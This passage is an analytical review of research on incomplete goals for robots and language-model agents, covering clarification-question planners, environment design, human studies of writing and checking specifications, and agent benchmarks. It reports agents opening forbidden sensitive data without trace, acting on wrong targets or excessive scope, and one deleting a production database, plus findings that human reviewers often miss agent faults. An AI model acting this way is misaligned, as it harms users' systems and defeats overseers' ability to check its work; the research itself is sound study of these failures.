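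The final ranking combines these probabilities with an estimate of how much each answer would help settle whether the goal is achievable. The question about using the ladder gets the highest possible score under the published formula. Yet in ten runs of the tea example, the robot asked an average of 4.2 questions per run and as many as eight. Ties could explain this. If the robot treats the ladder's weight of 1 as a probability, every question gets the same top score and the order is arbitrary.

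### Results on 25 planning problems

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five problems from each of five standard planning domains, running each problem ten times. The table shows the sum of the five problems' averages for each domain.

| Domain | Questions possible | Questions asked | Problems needing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 26.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Driverlog | 117 | 14.1 | 4 of 5 |
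| Elevator | 123 | 20.7 | 3 of 5 |
| Logistics | 62 | 30.9 | 2 of 5 |
| Rover | 267 | 29.3 | 4 of 5 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could reproduce everything the person expected, so it didn't need to ask any questions. These problems account for about 85% of the questions avoided. In the other 12, the robot still asked 121 of a possible 192 questions. The reduction was smallest in Blocksworld, in which a robot arm stacks blocks. Mechergui and Sreedharan connect this with the small number of facts in Blocksworld's final states.

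The only comparison was with a robot that asks about every fact. A comparison with a robot that asks in random order but uses the same stopping rule would show how much the ranking contributes. The tea example suggests it may contribute little.

The tests also made the problem easier than it would be with real people. People tend to leave out conditions that seem obvious to them, but Mechergui and Sreedharan created each incomplete goal by deleting a random condition from a complete one. They created the person's mistaken beliefs by randomly deleting some of the requirements and effects of actions, and then gave the robot those beliefs. A planner wrote the person's plan, so the plan had no careless detours. Every answer was also correct.

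Avoiding questions also has drawbacks. The robot's plan may achieve facts that nobody wants, such as the ladder being by the cupboard, because achieving them is easier than asking. It may also have side effects, such as a wet worktop, unless the model includes "the worktop is dry" as a separate fact.

### Working back from a reward

In later work on reward functions, Mechergui and Sreedharan remove the need for a plan. They assume that the person wants the robot to visit some states and never enter others, and has chosen a reward in the belief that every optimal policy will do this. The robot can then look at the policies that are optimal in the person's model. The person can't have meant to forbid a state that any of these policies enters, or to require a state that any of them skips.

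This leaves a list of states that may be forbidden and another of states that may be required. The robot looks for a policy in its own model that respects both lists, and asks about a state only if it can't find one. For example, if the robot has a shortcut that the person doesn't know about, but the longer route is open, it will take the longer route without asking, even if the person would have been happy with the shortcut.

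The published equations mistakenly set the robot's minimum frequency of visits to each required state at zero, a condition every policy meets. The method needs a frequency above zero, which in a linear program, the kind of optimisation problem it uses, means setting a small positive minimum.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method in five kinds of grid world, with grids from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.25, far fewer than the number of states, and the slowest setting took just under four minutes. They compared the method with a simplified form of inverse reward design that used the same two lists but could not ask questions. The policies from inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 of the person's expectations on average. An older method that asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

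The new method should violate no expectations, but only if the robot has the right model of the person's beliefs and the person answers correctly. The comparison mainly shows the benefit of asking the person, since the simplified method had to guess wherever the two lists conflicted with what the robot could do.

### Things the person thinks are unavoidable

People also leave out things they think will happen anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre. They may be looking forward to both, but see no reason to mention them. A planner that knows about the metro could send the tourist underground, where they would see neither.

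A bottleneck is a state that every route to the goal must pass through. Tulli and colleagues assume that any unstated goal is a bottleneck in the person's model. The robot needs only a set of possible models that includes the person's actual one. It finds the bottlenecks in each model and combines them into one list of candidates. To test a state, it adds a large penalty for entering that state, which is a bottleneck if the best policy can't reach the goal without incurring the penalty.

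The robot then works out which candidates it can visit on the way to the goal. If it can visit them all, it has nothing to ask. Otherwise, it first asks about any candidate that it can't reach at all. It has to settle these eventually, and if the person says yes to any of them, the search ends because the robot cannot do what the person wants. It plans the remaining questions to keep their expected number as low as possible. Tulli and colleagues prove that starting with the unreachable candidates never increases the expected number of questions.

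They compared this strategy with asking about every candidate in four kinds of grid world.

| Grid | Questions, asking about everything | Questions, planned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 3.7–4.8 | 2.0–3.3 |
| 6 × 6 | 3.7–7.7 | 3.2–4.3 |
| 8 × 8, three of the four worlds | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| 8 × 8, four connected rooms | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The savings were largest on the 8 × 8 grids, but the robot needed more than five minutes there to narrow down the candidates. Each setting had only three trials, so some of the differences on the 6 × 6 grids could be due to chance.

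The method would find the missing condition in the tea order only if the person believes that all the leaves in the house are good. Picking up good leaves is then a bottleneck in their model, so the robot will consider it. If they know about the poor leaves but forgot to mention quality, picking up good leaves isn't a bottleneck, and the robot will miss the condition.

Tulli and colleagues point out that the set of possible models can be as large as the designer likes, even infinite. But a set that contained every possible model would be little help. For any state, we can imagine a map on which every route passes through it, so every state would become a candidate. The robot therefore still needs a fairly good idea of what the person believes.

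### Asking language models to name hidden goals

A language model might be able to infer missing conditions without a purpose-built algorithm. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested this in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* with 500 problems from five planning domains. Each problem had two to six true goals, and they removed at least one from the robot's instructions. They also added two to four false facts to the person's picture of the starting state, so the person's plan worked in that picture but not in reality.

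The language model received the robot's goals, both versions of the starting state, the rules of the domain and the person's plan. It had to name the person's goals, and an answer was correct only if it included every goal and nothing else.

The main results come from two fairly small open-weight models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B. Two others, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B, often ran out of time or could not fit the problem within their input limit. None of the four is among the strongest models available in late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models could do.

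None of the models asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence about their tendency to ask, because the prompt required a final answer and nobody was there to reply.

Without questions, Gemma and Qwen were usually wrong. Sikes and Sreedharan tried two wordings of the prompt, which gave 20 results across the two models and five domains. In 17 of these, at most 33% of the answers were exactly correct. The models did better at finding individual goals. With the first wording, Qwen found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the domain, and Gemma between 30% and 49%. But an exactly correct answer has to include every hidden goal, and a model with a 70% chance of finding each of two goals would find both only about half the time.

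### When the models had to ask

In a second experiment, the models first had to write a list of questions for the user. Gemma wrote two on average, Qwen four and Mistral six. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, played the user and answered the questions based on the true goals, which it could see. The model that had asked the questions then tried again to name the goals. The table shows how often the models named the goals exactly, first without questions and then with them.

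| Domain | Gemma, first wording | Gemma, second wording | Qwen, first wording | Qwen, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% → 42% | 11% → 47% | 19% → 27% | 18% → 28% |
| Childsnack | 20% → 18% | 17% → 22% | 24% → 13% | 20% → 11% |
| Driverlog | 31% → 32% | 16% → 30% | 39% → 31% | 33% → 36% |
| Rovers | 22% → 21% | 13% → 25% | 52% → 37% | 43% → 32% |
| Satellite | 4% → 8% | 1% → 10% | 12% → 11% | 1% → 11% |

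Questions helped both models in Blocksworld, and with the second wording they helped Gemma in every domain. But with the first wording, Qwen did worse with questions in four of the five domains. Sikes and Sreedharan conclude that the first wording without questions worked best overall. Simple averages over both models and all domains don't support this, since that prompt averages 23.6% and the two prompts with questions average 24.0% and 25.2%. The differences are small, and the averages combine Gemma, which gained from asking, with Qwen, which mostly did not.

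The results were mixed partly because the models added goals the person didn't have. With the first wording, the share of Qwen's answers containing at least one such goal rose from 11% without questions to 36% with them. Gemma's share rose from 17% to 33%.

The simulated user was also unreliable. It sometimes made false statements, for example that the goals in the problem file were complete. At other times it listed all the true goals, so the model only had to copy them. Sikes and Sreedharan don't report how often either happened. The experiment therefore can't separate a model's skill at asking questions from the quality of the answers. It also allowed only one round of questions, so a model could not follow up on a confusing answer.

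These scores aren't directly comparable with the planning algorithm's, although the algorithm and the language models both had access to the person's plan and beliefs. The algorithm deliberately achieves facts nobody asked for if this saves a question, whereas a language model that listed an extra goal got no credit. A fairer comparison would give both the same problems and check whether the resulting plans did what the person wanted.

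### Changing the environment instead

If a robot might misread its goal, another option is to change its surroundings so that a misreading does less damage. In *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024) describe a greenhouse where someone asks a robot to water the plants. The person expects it to use a watering can, but it uses a hose and splashes the heat lamps, which shatter and start a fire. Removing the hose beforehand would have prevented this without changing the robot or its instructions.

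Sikes and colleagues define goal state divergence as the set of facts that differ between the final state the person expects and the one the robot reaches. Suppose the person expects an empty can, a dry hose and intact lamps, but the robot leaves a full can, a wet hose and broken lamps. Three facts differ, and the measure doesn't weight them by importance, so a wet hose counts as much as a broken lamp.

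The person could have any of several plans in mind, so the exact divergence is usually unknown. Sikes and colleagues find its smallest and largest possible values by considering every plan the person might imagine and every plan the robot might follow. An ordinary planner can do this by choosing a plan for the imagined robot, then one for the real robot, and comparing the final states fact by fact. With a very large penalty for each match, the planner finds the pair of plans whose final states differ most, and with a very large penalty for each mismatch, it finds the pair whose final states differ least.

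The method then looks for the fewest changes to the starting state that bring the smallest divergence to zero and keep the largest within a chosen limit. Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse would not reduce the largest divergence, because the robot could still fetch it. But a robot that minimises its effort might well use the can instead, so the method can recommend more drastic changes than the situation requires.

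The tests measured only how long the search took, so they show that it is practical on small problems but not how much harm it would prevent. The search took about 4 to 118 seconds per problem, compared with 18 to 454 seconds for trying combinations of changes one after another. *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, 2025) explains how the tests guaranteed a solution. The person's picture of the starting state lacked exactly five facts, so five changes were always enough to make the two pictures agree. The goals also ensured that every plan ended in the same final state.

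Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, don't require a model of what the person believes. In their method, the robot plans its task and shows a person, whom they call the designer, some examples of the route it would take. The designer estimates the damage and chooses the change to the environment with the highest value of

(damage before − damage after) − cost of the change.

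The robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it might do 10 points of damage. Rolling up the rug prevents all the damage but carries a 2-point penalty, so its value is 8. Covering the rug with a thin sheet carries only a 1-point penalty but leaves 4 points of damage, so its value is 5. The designer therefore rolls up the rug, and the robot plans again because the change could also alter its route. If the robot can no longer finish its task, or takes too much longer, the designer undoes the change and tries another.

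The method works even if the robot's model contains nothing about rugs. In two test domains, it reduced side effects without stopping the robot from completing its task. But Saisubramanian and Zilberstein intend it for undesirable damage, such as a dirty rug, rather than dangerous damage, such as a greenhouse fire, because finishing the task takes priority.

### What each method needs to know

The methods differ most in what somebody has to tell the robot before it starts.

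| Method | What the person provides | What the robot must know about their beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions based on a plan | A goal, a plan and correct answers | Their exact model of the task |
| Questions based on a reward | A reward and correct answers | Their exact model, and that they expect an optimal policy |
| Questions about bottlenecks | A goal and correct answers | A set of possible models that includes theirs |
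| Language model, as tested | Some of the goals, a plan and, in one experiment, answers | The starting state they imagine |
| Reducing goal state divergence | A goal and a list of possible changes | Their exact model of the task |
| Environment shaping | Estimates of damage and a list of acceptable changes | Nothing |

A robot with a wrong model of a person's beliefs can overlook a missing goal condition, however many questions it is willing to ask. Suppose the person believes that the tin on the high shelf holds good leaves, but the robot thinks they believe it holds poor ones. When the robot simulates the person's plan, the result is a cup of poor tea. "Good leaves" is therefore missing from the list of candidate conditions, so the robot never asks about it.

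Sikes and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn a person's model once and use it for many tasks, or use one model for people with similar beliefs. This seems most plausible in a workplace where everyone has had the same training or used the same earlier robot. It would be harder in a stranger's kitchen, where the robot has little evidence of what the person believes about the cupboards or the robot.

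Environment shaping avoids this problem, but it needs someone who can recognise the harm in the robot's intended route. A person who had never thought about the lamps might watch the robot pick up the hose and see nothing wrong.

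## Studies of people stating and checking goals

Several of the planning experiments used software in place of a person. Studies with human participants measure how well people write down a goal they already know, and how often they notice that a written goal or an agent's work is wrong.

### Experts writing rewards

People usually design rewards for reinforcement learning by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. All eight self-driving research teams that described their process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had also used trial and error.

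Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. Food lay in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to be free of hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

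The simplest correct answer gives 1 point whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of participants added more guidance, such as points for quenching thirst, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed to reach the goal in at least one layout of the grid. Of the rewards submitted, 83% worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

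One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the values look sensible. Staying at the water earns about 0.3 per step. If the food is nine steps away, a trip to it earns 0.3 for each of the nine steps there, 1 for each of about ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and −1 for each of the nine steps back. The trip totals 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way there.

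The participant had ranked the four situations by how good they seemed, as 83% of the group did. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up its rewards over time.

The study covers a single toy task, and its prize may have encouraged some of the extra guidance. The designers of the ten best agents won a bonus based on cumulative performance, so participants had a reason to make their agents learn quickly. Still, many of the reward functions worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones, a pattern that Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assumed in *Inverse Reward Design*.

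### Writing goals in logic

A goal written in logic has no points to add up, but people make mistakes with it too. Many robot planners accept goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how facts may change over time. For example, a person might write

holding U in-Room-4,

where U stands for "until". The formula requires the robot to reach Room 4 at some point and to hold the first-aid kit at every step before that. A common misreading, which Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) use to introduce their LTL tutor in *Eventually, Understanding*, is that the first fact must become false when the second becomes true. A person who reads the formula this way expects the robot to put the kit down in Room 4. But a robot that walks in and never lets go of the kit also satisfies it.

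Some people make a different mistake and think the robot may stay in the corridor forever, as long as it keeps hold of the kit. In *Little Tricky Logic*, a study by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), about half of a class of 57 students misread "until" this way. The study began after two of the researchers attended a robotics talk whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

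Greenman and colleagues asked students who had taken lectures on LTL, and researchers who had worked with it, to translate between English and LTL in both directions. The table shows how often they were wrong.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 later students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula from English | 47% | 28% | 47% |

When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was to leave out "always". Without it, a formula such as "the fire door is closed" applies only to the first moment, and a planner may leave the door open from the second step onwards. The goal is then incomplete, like the order for tea, although here the writer had the missing condition in mind.

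These error rates partly reflect ambiguity in the English. In the larger class, 18 answers fitted a reasonable reading that the researchers had not intended. For instance, "Blue will turn on" could mean that the blue light must be off first. The students also had no software to check what their formulas meant.

### Are goals easier to state than rewards?

The grid-world study gives some support to Mechergui and Sreedharan's view that goals are easier to state, because the correct reward did little more than restate the goal, and participants made mistakes when they added to it. But the researchers supplied the goal, so participants never had to state one themselves.

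*Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) describes reward functions as unintuitive and usually a job for experts. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), Shi and Knox have non-experts start with a task in ordinary language, break it down into objectives and measurable outcomes, and answer questions about their preferences to set the weights. Some tasks are hard to break down this way. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (2022) points out that people find it hard to specify what makes a robot's walk look natural, so they usually compare examples of behaviour instead.

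None of these studies asked people to express the same task both as a goal and as a reward. The researchers' 28% error rate in LTL and the 53% of invalid rewards are not directly comparable, since the tasks, participants and scoring all differed. A fair test would give two groups the same task, ask one for a goal and the other for a reward, and check what an optimal agent did with each. The evidence so far shows that even trained people find rewards hard to write, and that goals also become hard when people have to write them in logic. People can avoid the notation by stating goals in ordinary language, but the agent then has to work out what they meant.

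### What people leave out of instructions

People omit details even when they have been given them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes an earlier study in which hired annotators received a complete instruction and had to pass it on through a chat. They passed on all of it only 34% of the time. Misunderstanding the task therefore can't fully explain why people state incomplete goals.

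*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) finds that leaving out one key detail lowers research agents' scores on many queries. How much an omission matters also depends on who is writing. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) explains that someone who wants a single answer can keep trying until they get a satisfactory one, whereas a developer's prompt has to work for many users in situations the developer never sees.

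Guidance can help people write goals more carefully. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) tested guidelines that tell people what to include for a particular kind of task. The guidelines reduced the rate at which a model declined to answer by up to 93% on school maths problems with missing information, but by only 6% on medical questions. It may be easier to remind someone to include every number in a sum than to list every symptom that could matter. The study used software in place of human prompt writers, and real people might follow the guidelines less faithfully.

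Writing a goal carefully helps most with details the writer already knows are relevant. It helps less with conditions the writer has not thought of, and a more precise language introduces its own errors. The invalid rewards suggest that people should also test a goal under varied conditions, because a designer who tried only adjacent corners would have missed many of the failures.

### Checking rules before a robot follows them

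People who can't always write a correct goal may still be able to recognise an incorrect one. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the use of logic to specify and check systems. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag, with rules for one team's robots written in signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL and can express time limits and measurements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, which is close to deciding whether any plan could achieve the stated goal but not the intended one.

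Participants chose among three answers: the rules guaranteed a win, they allowed a loss, or no plan could satisfy them. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the 60 cases, so someone who approved every case without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

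Neither translating the symbols into English nor showing the rules as a decision tree significantly improved accuracy. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to make people check more thoroughly. Each of the 55 participants judged ten sets of rules, this time with only two possible answers. Some had to draw paths for the robot before answering. To approve the rules, they needed three winning paths that obeyed them. To reject the rules, they needed one losing path that obeyed them. For half of the participants who drew paths, software checked that the paths obeyed the rules.

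Drawing paths increased the time people spent from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Their accuracy was 66% or 67%, which was not significantly different from the 62% for those who only answered, and guessing would have scored 50%. Three winning paths do not rule out a losing one, so a person could follow the procedure correctly and still approve bad rules. One participant had a better method. They imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and checked whether the rules would stop it.

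### Noticing what an agent assumed

Most people who use an agent see its plan and its results rather than a formula. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of day tickets. Participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, but ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

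In six attempts, the agent estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the old interface and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out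 of 7 with the old interface and 4.8 with the new one.

The lists may have given false reassurance. The researchers wrote them by hand from the agent's own record, so any requirement wrongly recorded as met had a tick beside it.

People can also miss faults in an agent's work when they have the full requirements in writing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement in the written brief or failed in an unusual case. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

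Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

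### What approval is worth

A person's approval is evidence that an agent's work is right, but it is often weak. Reviewers using Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface accepted every correct answer and 11 of every 24 wrong ones. If one answer in five were wrong and reviewers performed the same way, about 10% of the answers they approved would still be wrong. Approval would halve the error rate, but a system could not safely treat approved answers as certainly correct.

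Approving a plan in advance has further weaknesses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Agents also make many assumptions only after they start work. For example, someone reviewing a plan to "look up the ticket prices" would not know that the website would ask where the family lived.

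Reviewers might do better with a more specific question. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for plans that only just obey the rules and show them to the reviewer. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose between several sets of rules instead of approving one. Neither group tested its suggestion.

### Laboratory tasks and experienced operators

Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures to real operators and list several differences. Every participant was new to the task, while an operator may have years of practice. Operators also have some idea of how often their system is right, and may lose their jobs or endanger people if they approve something unsafe. Participants missed out on only 67 cents for each wrong answer and a chance at a $25 prize.

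Programming experience might help people fix hidden faults. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of them and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Laboratory studies can also make people look more careful than they would be at work. Some participants who judged the web agent's answers redid the task themselves, and several said they wanted an easier way to check because they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. In the programming study, the agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks. An operator whose agent is almost always right has much less reason to look closely, so records of how people approve agents' actions in real use are better evidence of how such operators behave.

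In most of these experiments, the researchers also decided what counted as correct. Operators checking their own goals know things that a brief would leave out, which could make some errors easier to spot. But they may also change their minds, and several people in the first web-agent study revised their requests after seeing part of the result. A laboratory task with one fixed answer can't measure how well people oversee an agent while they are still deciding what they want.

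## Controlled tests of language-model agents given unclear goals

A language-model agent may return the wrong result because it lacks skill or because its instruction leaves out information. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the task, tools and correct outcome fixed and changing only the instruction. If an agent succeeds with the full instruction but fails with a vaguer one, the wording is the likely cause. However, the full instruction defines the correct outcome, so an agent given the vaguer one can make a sensible choice and still fail.

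### Ambiguous and missing information

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 48 computer tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, repairing software and writing a sales report. Each task had a full instruction and six weaker versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. The goal is the required result, the context includes details such as which files and tools to use, and the constraints are rules about what the agent may open or change.

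In one task, the full instruction is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous-goal version replaces this with a request for "a suitable summary" of the file. The missing-goal version includes the file's name but no instruction for what to do with it. In all three versions, the line count is the only correct answer.

Huang and colleagues tested five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro) in four harnesses. A harness is the software around a language model that supplies its context and runs its tool calls. With three attempts at each of the seven versions, there were 20,160 runs. The models are newer than those in the other tests below, but stronger ones were available by late 2026.

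A run counted as a success if the agent completed the intended work and also obeyed every rule in the full instruction.

| Instruction | Completed the work | Obeyed the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
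| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

### Unfinished work and broken rules

Unclear goals mostly prevented agents from completing the work, while unclear constraints mostly led to finished work that broke the rules. This is because an agent needs to know the goal to finish a task but can finish without knowing what to avoid.

When the instruction omitted the goal, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness failed to take the required final action in 71.7% of runs. When the instruction omitted the constraints, the agent failed to take that action in only 2.9% of runs, but it opened sensitive data in 95.0%, compared with 0.7% under the full instruction.

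People can easily notice unfinished work, but an agent may break a rule without leaving a trace in the result. Huang and colleagues compared 12 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro on a task about web traffic, and the model wrote the same report, byte for byte, in all of them. In some runs it had also opened secret material, but someone who checked only the report could not have told which ones.

Unclear context mainly made agents search. With ambiguous context, they used 69% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than with the full instruction, but succeeded much less often.

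The 0% success rate for missing constraints should be interpreted more cautiously. In the meeting task, the full instruction forbids opening "validation packets", and the tool that opens them carries a warning. The version with missing constraints removes both the rule and the warning, and tells the agent to use any validation material that seems useful. An agent that follows these instructions therefore breaks a rule it has never seen. The result shows that an agent can finish its work while violating what the person intended, but not how often agents break unstated rules that a careful person would have guessed.

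### How often agents asked

Agents could ask for clarification, but nobody answered. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question:

estimated success = (1 − C) · J + C · F.

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the average success of the same model and harness on the same task with the full instruction.

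| Instruction | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs, and 95.2% of those runs failed. On the same tasks, agents given the full instructions succeeded 80.3% of the time. Multiplying the three percentages gives a gain of about 24 percentage points.

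The estimates are probably too high, because they assume that a question about one detail recovers the entire instruction and ignore any rules the agent broke before it asked. Even so, the gains are small for constraints. Agents seldom asked about them, since an agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists.

The harness made a large difference. On average across the six weaker instructions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw, 10.7% in Codex, 9.5% in NanoBot and 8.5% in OpenClaw. The estimated gain was about 16 points in NullClaw and between 5 and 7 in the others. The effect also depended on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% of runs in NullClaw and 19.4% in OpenClaw.

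### What the success rates count as failure

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that asked a good question and waited was counted as failing. Huang and colleagues examined 141 missing-goal runs of GLM-5.3 in Codex. In 112 of them, the agent left the work unfinished without breaking a rule. It had asked for clarification in 55 of these. Stopping may well have been the right decision in those 55 runs, so the 12.5% success rate understates how sensibly agents behaved.

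Runs also stopped after 300 seconds. The time limit had little effect on the overall pattern, since excluding runs that timed out raises success by at most about three points for any instruction. But it does distort some comparisons between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time with the work unfinished in 17.5% of its runs with weaker instructions, compared with 0.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### Acting on the wrong object

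Stopping too early wastes time, but an agent that guesses at an unclear goal can destroy something. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this risk with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 software operations tasks such as deleting old branches from a code repository or rolling back a release. They based the tasks on documented incidents, security flaws and the behaviour of real tools, and cite a case in which an agent deleted PocketOS's production database.

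Each task has 32 instructions, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of certainty about the target, and two levels of potential damage. This gives 2,208 prompts. Instructions with the clearest target name one object, while those with the vaguest target use a phrase like "the old one" when several objects fit. To vary the potential damage, the instructions place the same operation either in a contained setting or in a shared or production system. Agents could run commands without approval.

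A program compared the system before and after each run and checked for two faults. In a wrong-target fault, the agent changed an object other than the intended one. In a scope fault, it did more than the task required, for example by running a command that deleted the right branch and several others. A test that checked only whether the task was completed could pass that run. Ji and colleagues count a run as a safe success only if the agent made the intended change without either fault.

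| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope | Either fault | Either fault, among runs that acted | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
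| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The agents had at least one fault in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives the first range as a share of runs generally, but the results support the introduction, which limits it to runs in which the agent acted. Claude Code, for example, had a fault in 27.0% of all runs and a safe success in 21.4%, so it acted in 48.4%, and 27.0 divided by 48.4 is 55.8%.

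The paper's separate figures for runs with no intended action and no fault are also wrong, or follow a different definition from the one it states, because adding them to the figures for safe successes and faults gives totals between 115% and 121%. The fault rates agree with the action rates that Ji and colleagues report elsewhere.

### Why vague targets did more harm than vague intentions

The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted, and compares the clearest instructions with the vaguest.

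| What changed in the instruction | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from named to vague | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Action, from clear to vague | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Potential damage, from low to high | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

A command needs a target, so if several branches fit the description "the old one", the agent can only pick one or ask. But if the instruction identifies a single branch, the context often shows what the person wants done with it. A warning about damage doesn't help identify the target, so it can only make the agent less willing to guess, not make its guess more accurate.

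In UnderSpecBench, agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the potential damage was low and 64.0% when it was high. Higher potential damage should have made them act less often. Suppose an agent is 70% sure which target to delete, and asking a question counts as a loss of 1 unit. If a wrong deletion in a test system loses 2 units, guessing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units, less than the loss from asking. If a wrong deletion in production loses 200 units, guessing has an expected loss of 60 units. The agent should therefore guess in the test system and ask in production.

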